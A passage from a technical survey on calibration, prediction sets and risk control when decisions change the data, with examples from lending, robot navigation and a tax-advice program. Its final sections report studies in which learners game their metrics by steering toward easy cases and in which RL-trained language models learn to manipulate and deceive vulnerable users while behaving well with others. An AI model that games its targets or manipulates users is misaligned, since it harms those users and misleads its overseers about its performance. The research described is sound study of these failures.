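The average in step 2 is a replayed loss, and the second margin converts it into a bound on the induced loss. Li and colleagues assume that moving from λ to λ′ changes the distribution of losses by at most s(λ′ − λ), again in earth mover's distance. The true risk of λ′ is therefore at most the replayed risk plus s(λ′ − λ), and the margin is large enough to account for this shift if τ is at least s.

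They proved that, with high probability, every setting the method deploys has a performative risk of at most ε. The last setting deployed also has a performative risk of at least ε − Δ, where the user chooses the tolerance Δ. A smaller tolerance requires more data and smaller moves. If no plan can meet the tolerance with the available data, the method stays at the safe setting.

In the lending example, s is 0.4. Suppose the lender has so much data that it can ignore sampling error, and that trial loans always reveal the current default rate. With τ = 0.4, the two ways of calibrating compare as follows:

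| Stage | λ when recalibrating | True risk | λ with the shift margin | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.29 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.096 | 0.30 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.102 | 0.31 | 0.098 |

Both methods approach 0.309, but only the one with the margin stays below the target throughout. If the lender guesses τ = 0.1 instead, its first move is to 0.33, where the risk is 0.111.

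Li and colleagues tested the method on a public credit data set from Kaggle, using a sample in which half of the applicants later became seriously delinquent. A model scored each applicant's risk. The system approved low scores automatically and sent the rest to a human reviewer, and the loss was 1 for each automatic approval of someone who became delinquent. Applicants reacted by lowering their scores by 0.3 whenever this was enough to get automatic approval. The target was 0.3 with a tolerance of 0.082, and each stage used 2,000 cases.

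In this simulation, the researchers could check that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. With τ of at least that value, the final risk stayed within the target, as the theorem predicts. It also did for some smaller values, including 0.5, which suggests that the worst-case margin was larger than this population required. A larger τ made the moves smaller and the process longer. The target was lenient. Only half of the sample was delinquent, so an average loss of 0.3 means automatically approving 60 percent of the delinquent applicants.

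The method also extends to the average of the worst losses. When losses are rare, a low overall average is not very informative, so the experiment controlled the average of the worst 10 percent. The required margin is then ten times the sensitivity, because the whole shift could fall on that tenth of the cases. This experiment needed 10,000 cases per stage.

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the sensitivity in advance. Li and colleagues recommend estimating its range from knowledge of the field and choosing a high enough τ. Too high a guess slows the process. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and small early moves may not reveal the mistake. In the town with payday lenders, for example, borrowers hardly react until λ reaches 0.25.

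The caution also limits which settings the method can reach. With the up-and-down risk curve, it stops near λ = 0.2. It moves to a bolder setting only if its margins show that every setting in between is safe too, so it can't get past the risky stretch to 0.7.

### Prediction sets at equilibrium

Companies that retrain until their model is stable may also want prediction sets that are valid for the resulting population. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) worked out when this is possible. They measure the population's reaction by a number L, defined so that changing the predictor by a distance d changes the probability of any event by at most L·d.

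Their lending example shows how to calculate L. Suppose that getting a loan changes a person's chance of default by 0.3, and that moving the approval threshold by 0.01 changes the decision for at most 2 percent of applicants. The move then changes the probability of any event by at most 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, so L is 0.006 / 0.01 = 0.6. L is large if loans strongly affect people's finances or if many applicants are close to the threshold.

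Mahrous and Di Pietro proved a sharp boundary at L = 1. If L is 1 or more, no method with a limited number of observations can guarantee, for every such population, both that its sets reach the coverage target at equilibrium and that they sometimes exclude something.

The proof compares two worlds in which a forecaster announces a probability θ that an event will happen. In the rising world, the true probability is θ + d, capped at 1 − d. In the falling world, it is θ − d, with a floor of d. Retraining raises the forecast in steps of d until it stabilizes at 1 − d in the rising world, and lowers it in steps of d until it stabilizes at d in the falling one. At equilibrium, the event almost always happens in the rising world and almost never in the falling one, so a single-outcome prediction set that is valid in one world is almost always wrong in the other.

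To choose the right set, the forecaster has to find out which world it is in. But whatever it announces, the true probabilities in the two worlds differ by at most 2d. With 1,000 observations and d = 0.0001, any test is wrong more than a quarter of the time in at least one of the worlds. More observations would let the forecaster tell these two worlds apart, but for any number of observations there is another pair, with a smaller d, that it can't tell apart.

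The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every population with L above 1, and some of those populations may be easy to handle. Its worst case is also peculiar. Retraining from a forecast of 50 percent would take about 5,000 rounds to reach the equilibrium at 99.99 percent, and until late in that process the equilibrium is a very poor guide to the outcomes the forecaster sees.

If L is below 1, valid sets are possible but take more data. Suppose the event has probability a + Lθ when the forecast is θ. The stable forecast is then a/(1 − L). If L = 0.9, the stable forecast is 0.50 when a = 0.050 and 0.51 when a = 0.051, so an error of 0.001 in estimating a becomes an error of 0.01 in the stable forecast. To make up for errors ten times as large, the forecaster needs a hundred times as much data. In general, the data requirement grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times the ordinary amount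 at L = 0.5 and about 11 times at L = 0.7.

The method that achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, retrains until the early models no longer matter and then averages the later ones. It deploys the average model, collects fresh cases from the resulting population and uses them to set the margin. If the deployed model is a distance e from the stable one, the coverage at equilibrium is at most L·e below the target. The proof needs a smooth, strongly curved loss. Without these properties, the data needed may grow as 1/(1 − L)³.

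Mahrous and Di Pietro checked the rate in simulations with L between 0 and 0.7. The number of cases needed to bring the miss rate within 2 percentage points of its target was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. That is about 200 cases with no reaction and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The number grows about sixfold, rather than the elevenfold that 1/(1 − L)² alone would give, because the 97 doesn't depend on L. On the Kaggle credit data with simulated manipulation, the coverage of sets calibrated on the old applicants fell well below its 90 percent target as manipulation became stronger. The retrained sets stayed close to 90 percent but were much wider.

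In another simulation, L rose from 0.7 to 1.2. As L approached 1, the method kept its coverage only by returning the full set of outcomes more and more often.

### An average along the path

The long-run loss bound holds at any sensitivity, including in the two worlds from the proof, even if the forecaster doesn't know which world it is in. Suppose the forecaster announces 50 percent and uses the online update to choose its prediction sets, with a target miss rate of 10 percent. The event is close to a coin toss in both worlds, so a set with one outcome misses about half the time. Over time, about 80 percent of the sets contain both outcomes and 20 percent contain one, so the average miss rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

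The long-run bound does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the two results concern different quantities. Mahrous and Di Pietro require a set that is valid at the resting point and excludes at least one outcome. The long-run bound applies to misses on the outcomes that occur along the way, whether or not the system comes to rest, and it allows a set containing every outcome as a safe fallback. If retraining later moves the forecast towards 0 or 1, the update responds to the misses as they occur.

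Similarly, a single stable model may not exist, and Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding one can be computationally hard even when one exists. Their theorem avoids both problems because its guarantee for the mixture of past models is also an average over the path.

Performative Risk Control gives a guarantee for each setting it deploys and still works at high sensitivities. It doesn't seek an equilibrium of retraining, and it can always keep its current setting. Its sensitivity of 1.38 isn't comparable with L, because it measures changes in the loss per unit of λ rather than changes in the probability of every event.

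A company that only needs valid prediction sets for its current population doesn't need to reach an equilibrium. It can deploy a model, wait for people to react, and then set the margin using new cases. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's framework, this works for any L because people respond only to the predictor, not to the margin around it. If they also respond to the margin, changing it can shift the population again, so the data used to set it may no longer be representative.

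### Robots that respond to a safety margin

Robots that share a space respond to one another's margins. Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that cross a circular area while predicting each other's paths. One vehicle measures how far off its predictions tend to be and keeps that much extra distance as a margin. The others then steer differently, which changes the prediction errors and so the margin the vehicle needs.

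Their condition for convergence has the same form as the one for retraining. Repeated calibration converges if the product of two factors is below 1. The first factor bounds how much the paths shift per unit change in the margin, and the second bounds how much the calculated margin changes per unit shift in the paths. They also mix each new margin with the previous one to prevent large swings.

The experiment compared a single calibration on 1,000 recorded encounters with four rounds of calibration on 250 encounters each. In another version, the vehicles' prediction model was also retrained in every round. A miss means another vehicle was outside the predicted region, and a trip succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

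| Vehicles and method | Misses | Misses allowed | Collisions | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margin | | | 43% | 57% |
| Two, one calibration | 0.3% | 15% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, four rounds | 12.4% | 15% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, four rounds with retraining | 4.1% | 15% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three, no margin | | | 35% | 24.5% |
| Three, one calibration | 40.4% | 10% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, four rounds | 11.0% | 10% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
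| Three, four rounds with retraining | 7.1% | 10% | 0% | 97% |

When only one of two vehicles used a margin, a single calibration made that vehicle far too cautious, and some encounters ended in deadlock. When three vehicles all used margins, a single calibration missed four times as often as allowed. So an engineer who ignores the reaction can't assume the error will be on the safe side.

Repeated calibration overshot at first, much as the recalibrating lender did. With two vehicles, the miss rates in the four rounds were 0.2, 16.6, 12.3 and 12.4 percent. With three vehicles, the margins met the stopping rule after about four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit continued calibrating without retraining the prediction model, the margins began to swing again. They concluded that this resting point is unstable. The good results for three vehicles without retraining therefore depend partly on when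 the process stopped, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Preparing for the worst reaction

Calibrating in rounds requires deploying rules before they are right. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) avoids this by preparing for many possible reactions in advance. The engineer lists ways people might change their inputs, from no change to the most profitable manipulation. For each held-out person, the engineer then computes the prediction error under every listed reaction and keeps the largest.

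Calibration then proceeds as usual, using these worst-case errors. If the coverage target is 90 percent and the borrowers are exchangeable before anyone reacts, the set for the next borrower has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome under every listed reaction at once. This guarantee doesn't require retraining the model or waiting for the population to settle. However, the sets must be wider to allow for manipulations that most people may never attempt.

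The list can come from an economic model in which people weigh the benefit of a better score against the cost of changing their file, or from a simulator. Csillag and colleagues suggest that language models could simulate the applicants. If the true reaction isn't on the list, coverage falls by at most the average distance between the true reaction and the closest listed one, measured by how much the probabilities of the resulting files differ. But if the simulated applicants always add exactly two credit lines and the real ones add three, the files never match, so the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Csillag and colleagues therefore advise building some randomness into the reactions.

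They also assume that reactions change only the inputs, not the outcomes. The method can help a lender whose applicants open extra credit lines to look safer, but not one whose interest rates cause defaults.

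## When a bound is met without saying anything

A bound is vacuous if it is true but excludes nothing of interest. This can happen even when decisions have no influence on the data. Suppose only 3 percent of the people in a town would default if a lender approved everybody. If the lender's target is 0.05, any threshold will meet it, so meeting the target is no evidence of good lending.

### Slack larger than any possible loss

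Early in a run, a long-run bound on average loss can exceed the largest possible loss. In the earlier example with a target of 0.05 and a fallback that needs 200 rounds, the bound permits 210 extra losses. The ceiling on the average loss is then 0.05 + 210/T, which stays above 1 for the first 221 rounds, so even a system that fails every time satisfies the bound during those rounds.

The bounds for adaptive conformal inference can be much looser below the target miss rate than above it. Suppose the target is 10 percent, λ starts at 0.1 and the step size is 0.005. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula showing that the method can never have more than 21 misses too many. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) gives a similar formula, by which it can have about 180 too few. The upper limit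 on the miss rate is below 100 percent from round 24 on, but the lower limit doesn't rise above zero for the first 1,800 rounds, so a method that returned infinite intervals all that time would satisfy it. With a 1 percent target, that period lasts almost 20,000 rounds.

Slack matters only to someone who relies on the bound in advance. After the run, anyone with the full record can count the misses.

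### A premise nobody has checked

The usual fallback for prediction sets is the set of all possible outcomes, which conveys no information. An engineer who wants an informative fallback has to accept that it might not contain the true outcome.

Tu and Giesecke accept an extra assumption in exchange for finite intervals. One of their tests predicts the day's return on a Tokyo stock, using the same model's most recent errors on 386 US stocks, whose trading session has closed. When λ is so low that adaptive conformal inference would return an infinite interval, their method uses the largest of the US errors as its margin. The proof then has to assume that, given the past, the probability that the Tokyo error exceeds every US error stays below the target miss rate by some fixed amount.

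This is plausible if the Tokyo stock behaves like one more member of the group, since the probability is then 1 in 387. But Tu and Giesecke prove that past data can't establish this without further assumptions. They construct two worlds whose records have the same distribution up to the moment of prediction. In the next round, their set is certain to cover the outcome in one world but has an even chance of missing it in the other.

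When some outcomes are missing, a guarantee for all rounds requires another assumption. If outcomes arrive in a fifth of rounds and the miss rate in those rounds is 10 percent, the overall miss rate could be from 2 to 82 percent. Tu and Giesecke get a guarantee for all rounds by assuming that outcomes arrive at random.

### No loss for doing nothing

Suppose a system has no loss when it does nothing. If it acts in a share a of all rounds and its average loss is ε, its average loss in the rounds when it acts is ε/a. When a is no larger than ε, a bound of ε allows every action to fail. A lender with a target of 0.05 could meet it on any sequence of applicants by approving every twentieth one and rejecting the rest, without a risk model or any records.

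Full prediction sets, like the infinite intervals in protein design, raise overall coverage above coverage among the informative sets. Suppose a clinic has 90 percent coverage over all its patients but reports only the 15 percent of sets that clearly support a decision. Up to two thirds of the reported sets could be wrong. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) therefore aims to control the miss rate among the informative sets alone.

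### A predictor that ignores the data

Some methods meet the coverage target without learning anything. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one for prediction intervals. Suppose every error lies between 0 and D, and the target miss rate over T rounds is ε. The predictor uses a margin of D in the first (1 − ε)T rounds, which always covers the outcome, and a margin of 0 in the rest, which misses it unless the prediction is exactly right.

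With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, this gives exactly 100 misses. By this measure, the predictor is better than adaptive conformal inference, which could be up to 180 misses away from the target. Using the zero margin in every tenth round would also keep the average close to the target throughout the run. An adaptive adversary can't disrupt this, because the sets don't depend on the data.

Regret exposes the problem. When the margin is s and the true error is S, the quantile loss is

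ε(s − S) if s is at least S

(1 − ε)(S − s) if s is smaller than S

Suppose every true error is D/2. Each full set has a loss of εD/2 and each empty one a loss of (1 − ε)D/2, so the total is

(1 − ε)T × εD/2 + εT × (1 − ε)D/2 = ε(1 − ε)DT

A fixed margin of D/2 would have had no loss, so all of the loss is regret, which grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.1 and D = 1, the regret is 0.09 per round, no matter how long the run is. Adaptive conformal inference with a well-chosen step size has regret of at most order D√T.

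Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, instead measure the average distance between the probability of coverage in each round and the target. The predictor that ignores the data has a probability of coverage of 1 in nine rounds out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Its average coverage equals the target of 0.9, but these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 away from the target, so the average distance is 0.18.

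### How adaptive methods drift into full and empty sets

Adaptive conformal inference can produce similar sets. In its original form, λ is the target miss rate for the next round, and the margin is large enough to have covered a share 1 − λ of past errors. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) note in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* that nothing keeps λ between 0 and 1. The set is infinite when λ falls below 0 and empty when it rises above 1.

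With a 10 percent target and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers λ by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take λ from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next seven sets are infinite. With a step size of 0.01, a set would become infinite only after twelve misses in a row.

*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) counted infinite intervals in simulations and found far more with a step size of 0.05 than with 0.01. It also checked whether these intervals came at difficult moments. In one simulation, the larger step size produced 562 infinite intervals, and the smaller one gave a finite interval that missed in only 53 of those cases. Most of the others seem to have compensated for earlier misses on easier points.

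The data can make this pattern permanent. Suppose each error is larger than every earlier one, as might happen while a crisis deepens. No finite margin based on past errors is large enough, so λ falls below 0, and from then on about nine sets in ten are infinite and the rest miss. The average is on target, but no set is both informative and correct. If each error is instead smaller than every earlier one, λ rises above 1 and about one set in ten is empty.

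### Why a tight average requires wrong sets

Gui and colleagues' result on the accuracy cost of a tight average applies to a family of constraints, with a constant κ and a number β between 0 and 1:

|share of misses − ε| ≤ κ / T^β, for every T

With β = 0 and a large enough κ, every sequence satisfies the bound. With β = 1, the number of misses must always stay within κ of its target, as it does under adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size.

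They compare each method with an oracle, an ideal predictor that knows the distribution of the data and has exactly a 1 − ε chance of covering the outcome in every round. The cost is the expected number of rounds in which the outcome lies in one predictor's set but not the other's. For independent draws from one population, Gui and colleagues prove that the lowest cost any method can guarantee is of order T^max(1/2, β). After a million rounds with κ = 1, ignoring constant factors in the cost, this gives:

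| β | Permitted distance from the target number of misses | Rounds of disagreement with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15,800 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 15,800 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Learning the right margin from data already takes about √T rounds of disagreement, so the constraint doesn't raise the order of that number until β exceeds 1/2. Above 1/2, even a forecaster who knows the distribution needs on the order of T^β such rounds.

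This is because the oracle's total number of misses varies around its target like a random walk, over a range of order √T. The constraint confines this walk to a band whose width W is about T^(1−β). The walk is then at an edge of the band in roughly one round out of W, or about T/W = T^β rounds in total. At the upper edge, another miss would break the constraint, so the method has to return the set of all outcomes. At the lower edge, it has to return the empty set to guarantee a miss. If β is below 1/2, the band is wider than the walk's usual range and the edges rarely matter.

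The tightest constraint in the family has β = 1 and κ = 0.5. With a 10 percent target, each miss adds 0.9 to the running excess and each hit subtracts 0.1, and the excess must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. A method can then use what it has learned in only one round out of ten. In the other nine, it must return everything or nothing, so it behaves almost exactly like the data-ignoring predictor.

Gui and colleagues also give a method whose cost has the lowest possible order. It uses ordinary conformal sets and replaces one with a full or empty set only when the constraint requires it. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps has a higher cost because every outcome moves its margin. At β = 0.5, its cost is of order T^(3/4), or about 31,600 rounds out of a million, compared with 1,000 for the first method.

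### A hard limit on misses

Liu's constraint sets only an upper limit on misses. After every round t, the total number of misses can be at most εt, rounded down. With ε = 0.1, each of the first nine sets must therefore contain that round's outcome. This constraint might suit a factory whose budget for correcting missed faults grows by one repair for every ten parts it inspects.

A method that always returns everything would satisfy this limit too, so Liu asks how much larger the sets need to be than those of the best predictor with the right miss probability. The answer depends on when someone measures the total extra size. For independent draws, and under conditions on how set size changes with the miss probability, it is of order

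- log T at a final date known in advance
- T^(1/3) if the expected extra size has to stay low at every date
- √T if someone looks back at each run and picks its worst moment

After a million rounds, these are about 14, 100 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors, so the extra size per round becomes negligible. A one-sided limit requires little extra size because the method can build up a reserve of unused misses to offset bad luck, which a tight limit on both sides doesn't allow. Gui and colleagues likewise found that when the two limits differ, the looser one determines the order of the extra size.

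Liu tested the limit on California house prices. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded it in every run, by up to 12 misses. Returning a full set whenever another miss would break the limit prevented every violation. It made the intervals 2.9 percent longer on average with one prediction model and 4.1 percent longer with another.

### Asking for more than the average

One way to rule out empty guarantees is to limit the size of the sets as well. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) compares a method's intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have reached the coverage target on the same data. If the data are exchangeable, a method can match that length with high probability while its coverage falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks to zero.

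On arbitrary data, keeping intervals short leads to extra misses. Srinivas's algorithm keeps an interval until it would have missed more than εT of the outcomes so far. It then switches to an interval μ times as long as the shortest one that would have missed at most εT of them. An adversary can spread the outcomes over larger and larger scales, causing about εT misses at each one. If lengths range from 0.001 to 1 and μ is 5, there are about four scales, so the algorithm can miss about four times as often as intended, up to a constant factor. Srinivas proves that no algorithm can do much better, and that any algorithm with a length guarantee for arbitrary data must also have extra misses on some independent data.

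A limit on regret rules out the predictor that ignores the data, but ordinary regret can be low even when coverage is wrong. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona solve this with linearized regret, which replaces each quantile loss with a straight line that has the same slope at the chosen margin. The slope is ε after a hit and −(1 − ε) after a miss, so the slopes sum to zero exactly when coverage is on target. If the sum is large and positive, linearized regret is large against a low enough alternative margin, and if it is large and negative, against a high enough one. Keeping linearized regret low against every alternative therefore ensures correct average coverage. It also keeps ordinary regret low, because ordinary regret never exceeds linearized regret.

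A good average over a whole run can still hide long bad stretches, so Bhatnagar and colleagues limit regret in every window of consecutive rounds. Their limit for a window of k rounds is 15D√(k(log T + 1)), which is also loose. With T = 10,000 and a 10 percent target, any method with margins between 0 and D satisfies it in windows shorter than about 2,800 rounds. The evidence for shorter windows comes from experiments. When Bhatnagar and colleagues changed the amount of image corruption every 500 rounds, their two methods had the coverage closest to the target in windows of 100 rounds.

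Liang and colleagues aim for correct coverage in each round. Their method checks many recent stretches of data for an unusual number of hits or misses and recalibrates when it finds one. Checking only the total since the last restart could overlook a problem, because too many misses in one stretch can cancel too few in another.

An average can also hide differences between groups. In a test by Tu and Giesecke on hourly returns of US stocks, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.4 percent coverage overall but only 63.6 percent for the worst-covered tenth of the stocks. Their method gives more weight to similar stocks and adjusts λ separately for each stock. It raised coverage for the worst tenth to 84.8 percent, with intervals about 8 percent wider on average.

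These proposals make different assumptions about the data:

| Proposal | What it adds | Data covered by the proof of that addition |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets with occasional corrections (Gui and colleagues) | Nearly correct coverage in each round | Independent draws from one population |
| Hard limit on misses (Liu) | Little extra set size | Independent draws from one population |
| Selecting drivers to alert (Gollapudi and colleagues) | Few unnecessary alerts | Independent draws from one population |
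| Recalibrating after drift (Liang and colleagues) | Nearly correct coverage in each round | Independent draws from a changing population |
| Short intervals (Srinivas) | Length close to that of the best fixed interval | Any sequence, with extra misses |
| Regret in every window (Bhatnagar and colleagues) | Good margins in long windows | Any sequence of bounded errors |
| Linearized regret (Liu and colleagues) | Low regret as well as coverage | Any sequence whose errors don't grow too fast |

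The proofs for independent draws don't cover data that react to earlier sets, because such data aren't independent. The other three results do cover them, but they compare the method with fixed alternatives by replaying the recorded errors. If a vehicle's large safety margin makes the drivers around it swerve unpredictably, the recorded errors will be large. A large margin will then look necessary in hindsight, even if a smaller one would have kept traffic calm.

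## Meeting the target by steering into easy situations

A system that influences which situations arise can meet its target by making more of them easy. Suppose a tax-advice program gets simple and complicated questions, and never makes a mistake on a simple one. At first, half of the questions are complicated and the program gets a tenth of those wrong, so its average loss is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. If 90 percent of the questions become simple, the program can get half of the complicated ones wrong and still have an average loss of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. At 95 percent, it can get every complicated question wrong with the same average loss. Unlike a predictor that ignores the data, the program may still do most of its work very well.

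The share of simple questions can rise because more people ask them or because fewer people ask complicated ones. The average loss is 0.05 in each of these cases:

| Situation | Simple questions | Complicated questions | Wrong answers | Error rate on complicated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 500 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Simple questions added | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Complicated questions lost | 500 | 56 | 28 | 50% |

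If the program attracts more simple questions, five times as many people get wrong advice as before. If complicated questions disappear instead, fewer people get wrong advice, but 444 people get no answer and the rest face five times the original risk.

### Boldness earned in easy rounds

If a program with fixed settings received more simple questions, its average loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, and it wouldn't get worse at complicated ones. With the online update, the easier mix leads to extra mistakes instead.

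Suppose the program checks fewer sources as λ rises, and its chance of getting a complicated question wrong equals λ for λ between 0 and 1. When λ is zero or less, it checks every source and makes no mistakes, which gives it a safe fallback with K = 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 0.05, every simple question raises λ by 0.005. If half of the questions are simple, the rises and falls in λ balance when the error rate on complicated questions is 0.10. That rate rises to 0.50 if 90 percent of the questions are simple.

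The order of the questions matters too. Starting from λ = 0.10, a run of 100 simple questions raises λ by 0.5 to 0.60, so the next complicated question has a 60 percent chance of a wrong answer. Each mistake lowers λ by only 0.095, so it takes six mistakes to cancel that increase.

If the program gets 1,000 simple questions in January, λ climbs to 5.10. When the complicated ones arrive in spring, the program gets the first 44 wrong. Its average loss over all 1,044 questions is then 0.042, below the target. A smaller step size would slow the rise in λ, but if 90 percent of questions were simple, the long-run error rate on complicated questions would still be 50 percent.

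Distances to pedestrians can average out in the same way. In the run by Lekeufack and colleagues that ended in a collision, the robot's distance to the nearest person averaged 3.3 metres. That person was within about 2 metres for 25% of the time and within 0.87 metres for 5% of it, but the time the robot spent in open space raised the average.

### Robots that stop in a crowd

Caution alone can lead a robot into easy situations. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, although a safe path usually exists.

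*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that better predictions of each pedestrian's path don't solve this, because a robot can freeze even if it knows every person's trajectory. If people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, even though they would let the robot through. Trautman instead modeled how people and robots make room for each other. In a study of 488 runs in a busy university dining hall, a planner that didn't model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one that did.

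If the loss counts only collisions, every round a robot waits in a safe corner is an easy one. An online controller won't keep the robot there forever, because each of these rounds raises λ, but the robot then returns to the crowd less cautious than when it stopped.

Counting collisions per trip can also make a robot that rarely arrives look safe. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested planners in simulated crowds, including an older one that uses adaptive conformal prediction. With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, the older planner rarely collided, but it averaged 102 seconds per run and none of its ten runs succeeded. Their own method averaged 39 seconds and succeeded in nine.

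In another test, with eight pedestrians moving in random directions, the older planner collided in 10 percent of runs and the new method in 20 percent. But the older planner reached its destination in only 20 percent of runs, while the new method always did. The older planner therefore had one collision for every two arrivals, compared with one for every five for the new method. Small samples make the collision rates uncertain, but the difference in arrivals is large.

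### Cases that go elsewhere

Refusing or referring cases also changes the mix of cases a program handles. Suppose the tax program refers 400 of its 500 complicated questions to an accountant, and its owner counts each referral as a loss of 0. The program can then get half of the remaining 100 wrong and still meet its target. Referral may be good for the people referred, if the accountant has time for them. The accountant's record will probably look worse than the program's, because the accountant gets only complicated questions.

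Over time, people who keep getting referrals may stop asking, just as rejected borrowers may stop applying. The program would then have fewer complicated questions to learn from, and its worse answers to those questions could drive away more of the people who ask them. This can happen even if nobody wanted an easier mix of questions and the program's training didn't reward one.

### Incentives that appear in training

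Training can also teach a system to seek easier data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

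This incentive exists whenever some users are easier to predict than others. But many learning algorithms don't act on it, because they respond only to the immediate result of each prediction. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they built two simple tests to find out which training methods lead an algorithm to act on it.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round, so the learner can predict it perfectly. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round.

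The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. Boldness had the same kind of effect in the second two-state world. The researchers set the learner to value only its immediate reward, so it passes the test if it keeps defecting.

Ordinary learners passed both tests, but failures became common with population-based training. This method trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to cooperate gets better rewards in later rounds, so it is more likely to survive, even though no copy plans ahead. Larger populations and more frequent replacement led to more failures.

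Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also failed in three of five runs, without any population. It tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated after cooperating in the previous round. The reward from the earlier move then made cooperation look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became less likely to return if the top article didn't interest them. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The simulation made some shift inevitable, but population-based training sped it up while also improving accuracy. When learners were equally accurate, those with population-based training caused more shift than those without it only above 60 percent accuracy.

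The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any easier data a learner creates benefits another learner. In the simple tests, the swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping didn't work well for the recommender.

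A learner fails these tests if it shows foresight, but it needs foresight to achieve low policy regret. A learner that minimizes its induced loss has to consider how its actions affect later rounds, which gives it a reason to seek easy ones. In the two-state world, seeking easy rounds was desirable because every round counted and the system stayed in the good state. The recommender's score, however, doesn't include the users who left.

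In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to get approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

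If each manipulated user counted as a loss of 1 and everyone else as 0, the average loss would be at most 0.02, well within a target of 0.05. A loss based on the users' own ratings could be even lower, because successfully manipulated users give good ratings. The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce this behaviour, but we can't infer from simulated users how common it is in deployed models.

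### The dark-room problem

Cognitive scientists have a similar dispute about the brain. According to predictive processing theories, the mind's central aim is to minimize errors in predicting its own experience. The dark-room problem is the objection that a dark, silent room is extremely predictable, so people should seemingly want to find one and stay there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the dark-room problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist is Friston, who is known for the free-energy principle, which holds that all living things act to keep surprise low. He argues that surprise depends on an agent's expectations. If s is the sensory input and m is the agent's model of the world, the agent minimizes its average surprise under that model, H(s | m). A dark room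 minimizes only the variability of the input itself, H(s).

The surprise of an input is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If a person's model gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000 at any moment of the day, darkness has a surprise of about 10 bits, even though the input never varies. For a cave beetle whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprise is about 0.01 bits. To minimize surprise, the person should therefore leave a dark cave that the beetle should stay in.

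Friston's reply would mean judging the tax program partly by whether it receives the mix of questions it should. A month of only simple questions would then count against it, even if it made no mistakes.

Thornton, the information theorist, objects that the result now depends entirely on the model. In one example, several camera robots are supposed to film a football match, but each assigns different probabilities to images. One expects only blobs of colour, so it does nothing when it sees a pink blob. Another finds plain patches of colour improbable and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. Both robots minimize surprise without filming the match. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the best model. Clark, the philosopher, replies that someone still has to specify the robots' job and the period over which to average their surprise.

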